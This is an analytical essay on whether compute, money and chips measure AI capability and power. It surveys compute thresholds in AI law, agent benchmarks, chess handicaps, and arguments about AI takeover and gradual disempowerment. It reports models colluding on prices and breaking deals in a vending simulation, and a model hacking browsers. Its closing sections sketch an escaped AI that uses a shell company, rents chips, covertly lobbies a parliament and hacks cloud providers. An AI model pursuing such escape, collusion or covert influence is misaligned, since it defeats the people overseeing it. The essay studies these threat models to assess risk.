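The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the text of the European Commission's *Article 51* consolidated on 27 July 2026, although the Commission can amend it as algorithms and hardware improve. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

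California set its threshold ten times higher. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that the act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Most of the act took effect on 1 January 2026, and the National Law Review notes that some provisions follow in 2027. The compute figure is part of the definition of a "frontier model", so a developer can't avoid the law by showing that its model is weak. The act's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford compliance staff, but it indicates little about how dangerous a model is.

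Lawmakers knew the figure would miss some cases. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at roughly 2 to 6 times a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of estimates from 3 to 60 times. The difference between these rates is enormous once they compound. Suppose a certain ability takes 10²⁵ operations today, or about 10,000 H100s for 30 days. After three years, it would take:

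| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations after three years | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 for 30 days |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 360 for 30 days |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²² | 45 for 30 days |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 for 32 hours |

At the slowest rate, only a company or a well-funded laboratory could reproduce today's model, while at the fastest a student could do it over a weekend. *The Closing Window* argues that regulators who want to stop anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model would have to keep lowering the threshold for the clusters they monitor, and that small, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train one. If a single consumer chip were enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

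But the fastest estimates may not apply to small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement depends on scale. It extrapolates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both save a larger proportion of the compute in a large training run than in a small one. If that is right, somebody with 45 chips would gain less from the new methods than the yearly averages suggest, and the estimated rate of progress may partly reflect the roughly fourfold yearly growth in developers' budgets.

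Rising budgets, by contrast, are a reason to raise the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. To keep the EU's 2023 threshold in the same proportion to the largest training runs, regulators would have had to multiply it by 125 over three years, to about 1.3 × 10²⁷. But if the compute needed for a given level of ability fell threefold a year, they would have had to cut the threshold to 3.7 × 10²³ for it to keep marking the same level. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

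The right answer depends on what the threshold is for. A law meant to cover only the few most advanced models needs a relative figure, like Dowding's measure of a bidder's money against everyone else's. France and Germany's proposal makes sense for that purpose. But a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon remains dangerous even after better models appear, so a law aimed at that danger needs a figure that falls over time.

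### Similar compute, unequal models

Even models trained around the same time with the same amount of compute can differ considerably in ability. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as their earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. On a broad test of school and professional knowledge, Chinchilla answered about 67% of the questions correctly and Gopher 60%. The developer, hardware and amount of compute were much the same, so the difference came from knowing better how to divide the compute between model size and training text.

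*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for the same effect across many developers by putting models on a common scale of ability and comparing those trained with similar amounts of compute. At a fixed level of compute, ability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. Part of this spread is noise. If a developer releases two models a month apart and the second needs only a fifth of the compute for the same score, naively extrapolating to a full year gives an improvement of 5¹², or more than 240 million times.

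A model's ability also depends on how it uses compute after training. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature. Training compute has followed the same fivefold trend throughout. A forecast based on that trend alone would have missed the acceleration, because reasoning models also use a lot of compute on each answer. The legal thresholds don't include that compute.

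Counts of chips have a similar weakness. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. But *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its total computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 77% more agent work than a year before.

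Agents are often limited by memory and communication between chips rather than by operations per second. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and chips that share a model must also pass results to one another. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by memory and communication as well as speed of calculation. Its index is a better count of resources, but it still measures how much work agents can do, not how well they do it.

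### Why keep a threshold?

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of this, because they need only a rough filter. A regulator wants to find the few models that deserve expensive scrutiny, and almost all of the thousands of models published each year used far too little compute to be near the frontier. If the filter catches a harmless model, the provider has to write to the Commission, which is a small burden compared with the cost of a large training run.

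A developer can also estimate the count before training begins. By then it has had to reserve chips, choose the model's size and collect the text, so the formula gives the total to within a fairly small margin. The AI Act can therefore require notice as soon as a provider learns that it will cross the threshold. A test of ability can only come later, and its result depends on how hard the testers try and whether the model performs as well as it can.

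Large amounts of compute are hard to hide as well. By Epoch AI's figures, the largest data centres approach a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build. Satellite operators and electricity companies can hardly miss them. Smaller shipments are easier to conceal, but they can still leave traces in trade data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion worth of chips.

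These are good reasons to use compute to decide which new models to examine first, but not to treat every model below the threshold as safe. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, so that part of the small model's ability comes from computation that somebody else did. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anybody can download them and gain most of the ability without doing any of the training.

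### Equal money, unequal shops

Money is easier to equalise than compute. In Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. In the second version, every model starts with $500, and its score is the money it has after a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The published score is each model's average over five attempts.

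When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported average final balances of about $5,480 for that model, $3,840 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $1,470 for GPT-5.1 and $570 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro finished with nearly ten times as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both started with the same money, suppliers and customers.

In August 2026, Andon Labs published results from a harder version in which several models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. In this version, a model's earnings depended partly on its rivals' prices and on whether it believed their promises.

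Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy in Vending-Bench 2 could make roughly $63,000 in the year. Claude Opus 5's balance is about 18% of that, but the comparison is loose because the estimate is for a machine with no rivals nearby. The figure is also calculated, and nobody has shown that a person would earn that much.

Luck makes small differences hard to interpret. In the first version of the test, in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, but in its worst run it ended with $476, less than it started with. Suppose the balances of two models typically vary by $3,000 from run to run. With five runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about $1,900, so one model could easily finish $2,000 ahead by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a tenfold gap.

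The experiment gives every model the same starting balance, so it can't show that money is unimportant. A model with $20 could not fill its machine and would probably go bankrupt before its first sales. Beyond a certain sum, extra money would have little effect, because only so many people walk past a vending machine in a day. Between those extremes, the results show that skill can matter far more than the starting balance.

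Running a real shop is harder still. In Anthropic's Project Vend, which began in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800 in a little over a month. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model only said it would keep the request in mind. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) says the model could find suppliers and handle requests, but lost money through its mistakes and the discounts customers talked it into. Many of those customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed seeing what they could get away with, so the model might have done better with ordinary customers.

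The second phase went better. Anthropic and Andon Labs introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles at the same time, so we can't tell which change helped most. If the tools made the difference, the improvement is better evidence about the shop as a whole than about the model. People also supplied abilities the software lacked. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents at the company's seven real vending machines chose the stock, prices and suppliers, but could pay Andon Labs staff to help with orders and physical tasks such as restocking.

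How far money goes also depends on the target. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline experiment in which an AI model, GLM 5.3, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, though they think a stronger model or better prompting might succeed. This fits Baldwin's argument, since what $1,000 of computing lets an attacker do depends on which browser the victim uses.

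### Playing without a knight or a queen

Chess separates skill from resources more cleanly than shopkeeping, because both players can see all the pieces. By convention, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, which gives each side 39 points at the start. Chess programs, known as engines, have been much stronger than the best humans for about two decades. To make games between them more even, organisers remove some of the engine's pieces, which players call giving odds.

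| Year | Engine and grandmaster | Engine's handicap | Score (engine first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Rybka, Jaan Ehlvest | A pawn | 5½–2½ |
| 2008 | Rybka, Vadim Milov | A pawn and the first move | 1½–2½ |
| 2008 | Rybka, Vadim Milov | A rook against a minor piece | ½–1½ |
| 2016 | Komodo, Hikaru Nakamura | A pawn (two games), a rook against a minor piece (one game) | 1½–1½ |
| 2020 | Komodo, David Smerdon | A knight | 1–5 |

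A "minor piece" is a knight or a bishop, so an engine that starts without a rook is 2 points behind an opponent who starts without a minor piece. On these results, a grandmaster could hold his own when the engine started one or two points behind, and won easily when it started three behind. Nakamura played with 45 minutes a side plus 15 seconds a move, and drew all three games in the table. He lost a fourth game, in which the pieces were equal but he got four free moves at the start.

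More recent engines have done far better with the same handicap. Specially trained versions of Leela Chess Zero on the website Lichess have beaten many grandmasters while playing without a knight in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes per game. A version that starts without its queen beats strong club players at that speed, though grandmasters usually win if they have time to think. Longer games help the human at any handicap, because the engine relies on its opponent's mistakes and people make fewer when they aren't rushed. Thinking time is therefore also a resource, and a count of pieces doesn't include it.

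The improvement since 2020 came from a different sort of skill. A normal engine looks for the best move assuming its opponent will reply perfectly. When it is a queen down, practically every move loses on that assumption, so its search gives it little basis for choosing a complicated position over a simple one. The newer versions trained with the handicap against weaker play and learned to avoid exchanging pieces and to set problems that a human is likely to get wrong.

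These games show that a large advantage in skill can outweigh a visible disadvantage in resources, but the disadvantage is smaller than it looks. An engine without its queen has 30 points of material against 39, so its opponent has only 1.3 times as much. In the unequal wars that Arreguín-Toft studied, the stronger side's advantage was at least five to one. Skill also can't make up for every disadvantage, since an engine with only its king can't checkmate and can at best draw.

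Chess also suits an engine unusually well. The rules never change, nothing on the board is hidden, and an engine can play millions of practice games quickly, with almost no harm from its mistakes. A company negotiating with a supplier has no exact simulator of that supplier. Outside chess, people also have options that a chess player lacks, since they can sometimes bring in allies, replace what they have lost or decline to compete. But an AI agent may gain options too. It may be able to earn money, recruit helpers or run extra copies of itself, whereas an engine can add to its forces only by promoting a pawn. It would therefore be rash to use a result at queen odds to estimate how much money or weaponry a clever AI system could do without, which matters to arguments about AI takeover.

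### Models, companies and countries

How well computing power or money measures ability depends on whose ability is being measured. Training compute is a fair proxy for a model's ability when the models being compared are about the same age and their developers used similar methods, or when the gap in compute is very large. The money an agent controls is a fair proxy for what it can buy in an ordinary market at posted prices, but a bad one for what it can earn or for what it can get from someone who won't sell.

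A developer's money is a better measure, because it can buy chips. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49 times. The product, 5.2, is close to the observed fivefold growth in training compute. Developers can therefore turn money into compute at a fairly predictable rate, but slowly, because a company has to wait about two years for its own gigawatt data centre. In the meantime, a company with cash and no chips may have to rent them from a competitor.

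How much computing power other developers have also matters. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI's share of the total would then have grown by only about a third in 2025. A developer's total compute is a good guide to how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve. It is less reliable for predicting who will have the best model, because a developer has to divide its chips between those uses and may divide them badly.

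These totals are an even rougher measure of what a country's AI can do. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet in October 2026 the best downloadable model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A roughly sevenfold advantage in compute therefore went with a lead of about half a year over a model that anyone could download. That lead could still be decisive in a conflict lasting a few weeks.

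Most of the chips in the United States belong to private companies, which use them for their own research or rent them to customers, including foreign ones. A government could requisition the chips in an emergency, but it would still need models, engineers and time to make use of them. The national total of chips is therefore a better guide to what a state could do in a long crisis than to what its government can do at short notice.

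## Do AI risk arguments that tally resources commit the fallacy?

The amount of money and computing power an AI system has is not always a good guide to what it can do. The argument that AI systems will end human control by accumulating resources therefore needs a further premise about how they would use those resources to bring about the outcomes people fear. Short versions of the argument tend to omit this premise. More careful versions include it, but with little direct evidence to support it.

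### Where the word changes its meaning

A bare version of the argument runs:

1. An AI system acquires a great deal of money, energy and compute.
2. Such resources help an agent pursue almost any goal.
3. Whatever helps an agent pursue almost any goal is power.
4. So the system has gained a great deal of power.
5. If an AI system has a great deal of power, people can no longer stop it or shape their own future.
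6. So people can no longer stop it or shape their own future.

Step 3 is harmless if it merely stipulates that useful resources will be called "power", and step 4 then restates the first two steps. The problem is step 5. It is plausible if "power" means the ability to defeat opposition, since nobody can stop an agent that has enough of that ability. If "power" means resources, step 5 is a strong empirical claim that is often false of rich agents. In 2022, for example, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which the bank still owned but couldn't spend.

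The argument seems to work only because "power" changes its meaning halfway through, a mistake logicians call equivocation. Replacing the word with a more specific term shows this. If "power" means "resources", the first four steps are fine, but step 5 needs further support. If it means "the ability to defeat opposition", step 5 is fine but step 3 is false, because money helps with most goals without being an ability to defeat anyone.

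The repair is to add the premise that the system can use these resources to defeat any attempt to stop it, given its skill and what people and other AI systems will do in response. Someone who states this premise and argues for it doesn't commit the fallacy, even if the premise is false.

### From seeking power to keeping it

Carlsmith defines power as the type of thing that helps with many objectives, which could invite the equivocation, but he makes the doubtful step a separate premise in his six-premise argument. The fourth premise is that some AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", especially on a large scale.

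He takes this gap seriously in his estimates. He gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022. He originally gave the fifth premise 40%, so he thought people would more likely than not contain misbehaving AI even if it caused a trillion dollars in damage. If he had treated disempowerment as automatic once systems sought power on that scale, his original estimate would have been about 13%.

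He also describes what the outcome would depend on. A system may be excellent at hacking and still fail against the defences of its time, which other AI systems may have helped build. Developing new weapons or chips can require laboratories and factories that are hard to hide. A system that outperforms the best individual won't necessarily outperform a large organisation with good tools. Governments might also respond to a frightening failure with bans that would be unthinkable today. On the other hand, copies of one system might coordinate better than any human group, and a system might behave well for years while waiting for another crisis to weaken the people who could stop it.

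These considerations all concern skill and circumstances, so Carlsmith does supply the missing premise. His evidence for it is mostly plausible mechanisms, which is why he assigns it a probability instead of asserting it.

### What people would lose

Even if an AI system does gain abilities, people don't necessarily lose theirs. Bales considers a simple argument that AI systems will gain power and that people will therefore lose it, because whenever one party gains power another loses it. He replies that this premise is true of power over others but not of the power to do things. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more, while her patients, now healthy, can do more too.

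Bales separates three ways in which AI systems might disempower people. Domination means the systems have illegitimate power over people, the kind a tyrant has and a good basketball coach doesn't. Incapacitation means people lose the capacity to build decent daily lives, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised without being dominated or incapacitated. In one of his scenarios, they keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy for a civilisation in which people have no say.

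Each form needs extra conditions. An AI system has a reason to dominate people only if it is strong enough to control them but still has something to gain from their labour or lose from their resistance. Bales calls this range of capabilities the Goldilocks zone and thinks it may not exist. Force would also have to serve the system better than trade, and wars often damage even the winner. Large-scale incapacitation becomes plausible mainly if some systems have goals so broad that no quantity of resources would satisfy them. A system that only has to advise on one share purchase in the next minute, for example, would gain little from a continent's farmland.

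Bales identifies the conversion premise but does not establish it. For most of the paper, he assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power if they seek it. At the end, he lists what would have to be true for this to happen, including that the systems are much more capable than people at the relevant tasks, that they outnumber people, and that people voluntarily hand them a great deal of power. He considers the existing arguments for the most extreme assumptions speculative.

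One route to human disempowerment, however, hardly needs the premise. Suppose an AI system bought up a region's farmland, fenced it off and did nothing with it. The system would gain very little ability, but the farmers would lose their ability to grow food. A vehicle is often necessary for a power without being sufficient for it. Whisky loses its power to intoxicate when the alcohol is removed, but acquiring a vehicle often doesn't bring the power with it, as the Russian central bank found.

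In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about control, which they define as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, people can lose control because AI disrupts the systems they rely on, even if no AI gains control of anything. A count of what people stand to lose can therefore support a conclusion about their power, provided they have no substitute for what they lose. The farmers might have substitutes, such as savings and a nearby shop. They might also call the police, so their loss alone doesn't show that nobody can stop the system.

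### A smaller share of a larger economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed argument from losses. The argument doesn't require any AI system to seek power. It points out that about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can buy coffee because other people pay them to work. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, wages will shrink as a share of the economy, and firms will have less reason to produce what people want.

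Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but command a falling share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while people's total income only doubles, so that their share falls from 100% to 20%. They can buy twice as many shoes if the price of shoes stays the same, but only a fifth as much land if the price of land rises in step with the economy. Whether a smaller share means less power thus depends on whether people are bidding against AI-run firms for something scarce. Kulveit and colleagues name land, energy and raw materials as the things people might no longer be able to afford.

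Their account of the state relies even less on tallying. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated armed forces, funded by taxes on AI companies, would no longer need its citizens' cooperation. This argument is about how labour converts into political influence. Citizens gain influence from their labour because the state would suffer if they withheld it, and they lose that influence when the state has an alternative.

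*Gradual Disempowerment* also warns against the vehicle fallacy. Citizens might keep all their votes while the real decisions moved elsewhere, so a count of votes would show no change. Owning the machines may not be enough to keep power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the capital and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

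The weaker link in the argument is between being needed and having political influence, which the evidence supports only as a tendency. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of rentier states, which live on oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Pensioners may, however, benefit from living in states that still depend on workers, in which case their influence might not outlast that dependence.

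Kulveit and colleagues would like economists to track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, but this measure is also ambiguous. If a teachers' pension fund owns the AI systems, for example, their earnings go to retired teachers, and a rising AI share may not reduce people's income. The figure would be a better guide to human influence if it counted only money that no human could redirect. Kulveit and colleagues come close to this when they suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision.

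### Does superior skill fill the gap?

People who fear an AI takeover can reply that they never relied on resources alone. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, strategy, hacking and persuasion. Such a system could achieve more than people with the same sum of money, and could turn a small sum into a large one. Chess engines have beaten grandmasters despite starting without a knight, which shows that skill can make up for fewer resources, at least in a game.

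This is the best defence of these arguments. It refutes the charge that they ignore skill, but they still need evidence. Carlsmith defines the relevant tasks as those that "grant significant power in today's world" when an agent performs them at an advanced level. Advanced skill at these tasks therefore grants power today by definition, but he notes that the link between tasks and power can shift as society and technology change. If software became much harder to break into, a brilliant hacker would have less power with the same skill.

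Intelligence is another vehicle that people can mistake for power. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. His advantage comes from what millions of people have learned and built, and from the banks, laws and communications that let him use it. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians, working on it.

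Grace infers that an AI system's power would depend heavily on what society lets it do. A person's influence varies greatly with whether they have a job, legal rights and people who listen to them, and an AI system may have none of these. If companies sell its work, the proceeds go to its owners. She adds that intelligence brings people only modest rewards. By the figures she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people with an average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not have much influence in the world.

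The comparison among people is weak evidence about AI because, as Grace herself points out, an AI system might surpass people by far more than they differ from one another. The comparison between Alice and Bob is better, but it may weaken Grace's argument. Modern AI systems learn from much of what humanity has written down, so they start with a large part of Bob's inheritance. A company can also run thousands of copies of a model, which can share what they find. Such a group is more like a small society than a lone genius. Grace thinks AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, and she doesn't rule out that they would take power in the long run. Her argument counts mainly against the idea that one somewhat superhuman system would quickly overpower everybody.

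Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, combine these considerations in a formula that resembles the earlier schema of resources, skill and circumstances:

effective power = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here c is cognitive capability, a is autonomy, r is access to resources, d is the authority people have delegated to the system, k is its coordination and connections with others, and η is the surrounding institutions and controls. They give no way of calculating F. The formula is a reminder that a high value of c or r doesn't determine the result, and they stress that raising one of the factors needn't increase the danger.

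In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the effects of AI depend on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. They think people can let AI systems become more capable without giving them much more power, because a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They also argue that AI's effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations can adopt it, and adoption is usually slower than technical improvement.

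*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the obstacles this side of the debate has in mind, including regulatory approval, legal liability, the slow reorganisation of firms, and resistance from workers and the public. Earlier technologies of comparable importance took decades to transform economies. Those who expect faster change reply that sufficiently capable systems could adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that delay their own adoption.

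Institutions also change under pressure from the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that AI will spread at different speeds in different societies because their institutions differ, but also that the technology industry can influence the policymakers who write the rules. If one country's firms adopt AI quickly and prosper, its cautious neighbours may relax their rules to keep up.

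These institutional limits affect the two kinds of risk differently. A hospital's procurement rules slow down a company that wants to sell it an AI system, but not an AI system that breaks into the hospital's computers. Such a system would still need chips and electricity, which people could cut off once they noticed the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore stronger against a rapid economic transformation than against theft or sabotage. Because gradual disempowerment doesn't have to happen fast, slow adoption may only postpone it, though the delay would give people time to respond.

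### Power without possessions

Some people make the same mistake in reverse when they dismiss AI risk because an AI system has no money, weapons or body. They see that it lacks the usual vehicles of power and conclude that it can't do much.

An agent can use vehicles that belong to somebody else. A president's chief of staff may own little and command no troops, but still decide which papers reach the president. An AI system that approves a bank's payments can stop a business from paying its suppliers without having an account of its own. Even a system that only produces text can influence events if people act on its advice. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and blackmail among the ways a system might get people to do physical work for it.

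Sienicki and Sienicki answer the objection about bodies by arguing that a robot is only one of several channels of influence. They cite early experiments in which language models called other software and used the results. These experiments show that a model can act through tools under test conditions, but not that it can run a power station. A sensible sceptic would ask what a particular system has access to, who follows its recommendations and how quickly they could stop. A system has almost no power, however intelligent it is, if nobody reads its output and it is connected to nothing else.

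People can make the same error about human power when they put their confidence in an off switch. The switch is a vehicle, and whether people can stop a system also depends on whether they notice the danger in time, can find every running copy, have the authority to act, and can manage without the service. Suppose a hospital relies on an AI system to order its drugs and has dismissed the staff who used to do it. The director still has the switch, but using it might leave patients without medicine. A clerk who remembers the old procedure might add more to the director's control than a second switch would.

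### When more options help

Part of the appeal of the bare argument lies in its second step, that resources help with almost any goal. Sienicki and Sienicki state a precise result that seems to support this step. Let a policy be a complete plan of action, and let V be the value an agent can expect from following a policy, judged by its own goal. If Π₁ is the set of policies available to it now and Π₂ contains all of these and perhaps others, then

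best attainable V in Π₂ ≥ best attainable V in Π₁

Suppose a trading system can choose among three strategies worth 3, 5 and 7 to it. If it gains a fourth worth 2, it can ignore it and still get 7, and if the fourth is worth 9, it can get 9. As long as the old options keep their values and adding the new one carries no penalty, the value of the system's best option can't fall.

Acquiring resources usually breaks that condition. Suppose the system gets its fourth strategy, worth 6, by taking over a rival's servers. The bank notices and restricts the system's account, which reduces the values of the old strategies to 1, 2 and 4. The system now has more options, but its best one is worth 6 instead of 7. Acquisition can also take time, use up money or frighten people into forming an alliance. Baldwin's example of a mayoral candidate who acquires nuclear weapons is an extreme case.

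The result also has narrower limits. The extra options may leave the best value unchanged, and then the agent has no reason to seek them. A trained system may fail to find or use its best policy. And V measures how well the agent can do by its own standards, which may have nothing to do with whether people can stop it. For example, a larger library of openings helps a system whose only goal is to play chess, but doesn't make it harder to switch off.

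### Ten million dollars and three outcomes

Suppose an AI system has escaped its developer's supervision. It uses a shell company to control $10 million and rent 200 AI chips at $2 an hour each, which costs about $3.5 million a year. We can't usefully say how much power the system has until we specify the outcome at issue.

| Outcome | What its resources contribute | What else would have to be true |
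|---|---|---|
| It keeps running for a year | The whole rent, with $6.5 million to spare | The bank and the cloud company go on dealing with it |
| It defeats a bill in a national parliament | Enough for a substantial campaign | It changes enough votes, and nobody exposes it |
| It makes itself permanently impossible to stop | Very little | It gains far more resources and overcomes everyone who reacts |

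The inference to the first outcome is fairly good, because companies sell computing time at posted prices and anyone who can pay can usually buy it. But the outcome isn't certain. The cloud company may check its customers' identities, or the bank may ask where the money came from.

For the second, suppose the bill would require cloud companies to make those checks. It needs 101 votes out of 200, and 110 members support it. The system has to change ten minds, and it has $650,000 for each. But members' votes have no set price, and an attempted bribe could get the shell company taken to court. The system might succeed by finding a sincere objection to the bill and helping a respected business group publicise it, which could cost very little. But if a newspaper traced the campaign back to the system, the bill might get 150 votes. The money makes success possible here, but skill and secrecy determine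 whether the system succeeds.

The tally is almost useless for the third outcome. The largest known data centre has thousands of times the computing capacity that the system rents, and governments could use other AI systems against it. Ten times as much money would let the system run far longer and might or might not help with the bill, but would barely change its chances of becoming unstoppable.

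A system with only $10 million might still be dangerous. GLM 5.3 needed only about $1,000 to break into each version of Firefox. If our system could do the same to cloud companies, it might obtain far more chips than it could afford to rent. We would learn more about its prospects by testing its hacking against current defences than by checking how much money it has.

Suppose it could reach the third outcome only by taking 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success. If the steps were independent, it would complete all of them about 36% of the time. If ten such systems tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 99%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, since catching the first system would put people on guard against the others. How much this lowered the risk would depend on how quickly people shared what they had learned and acted on it.
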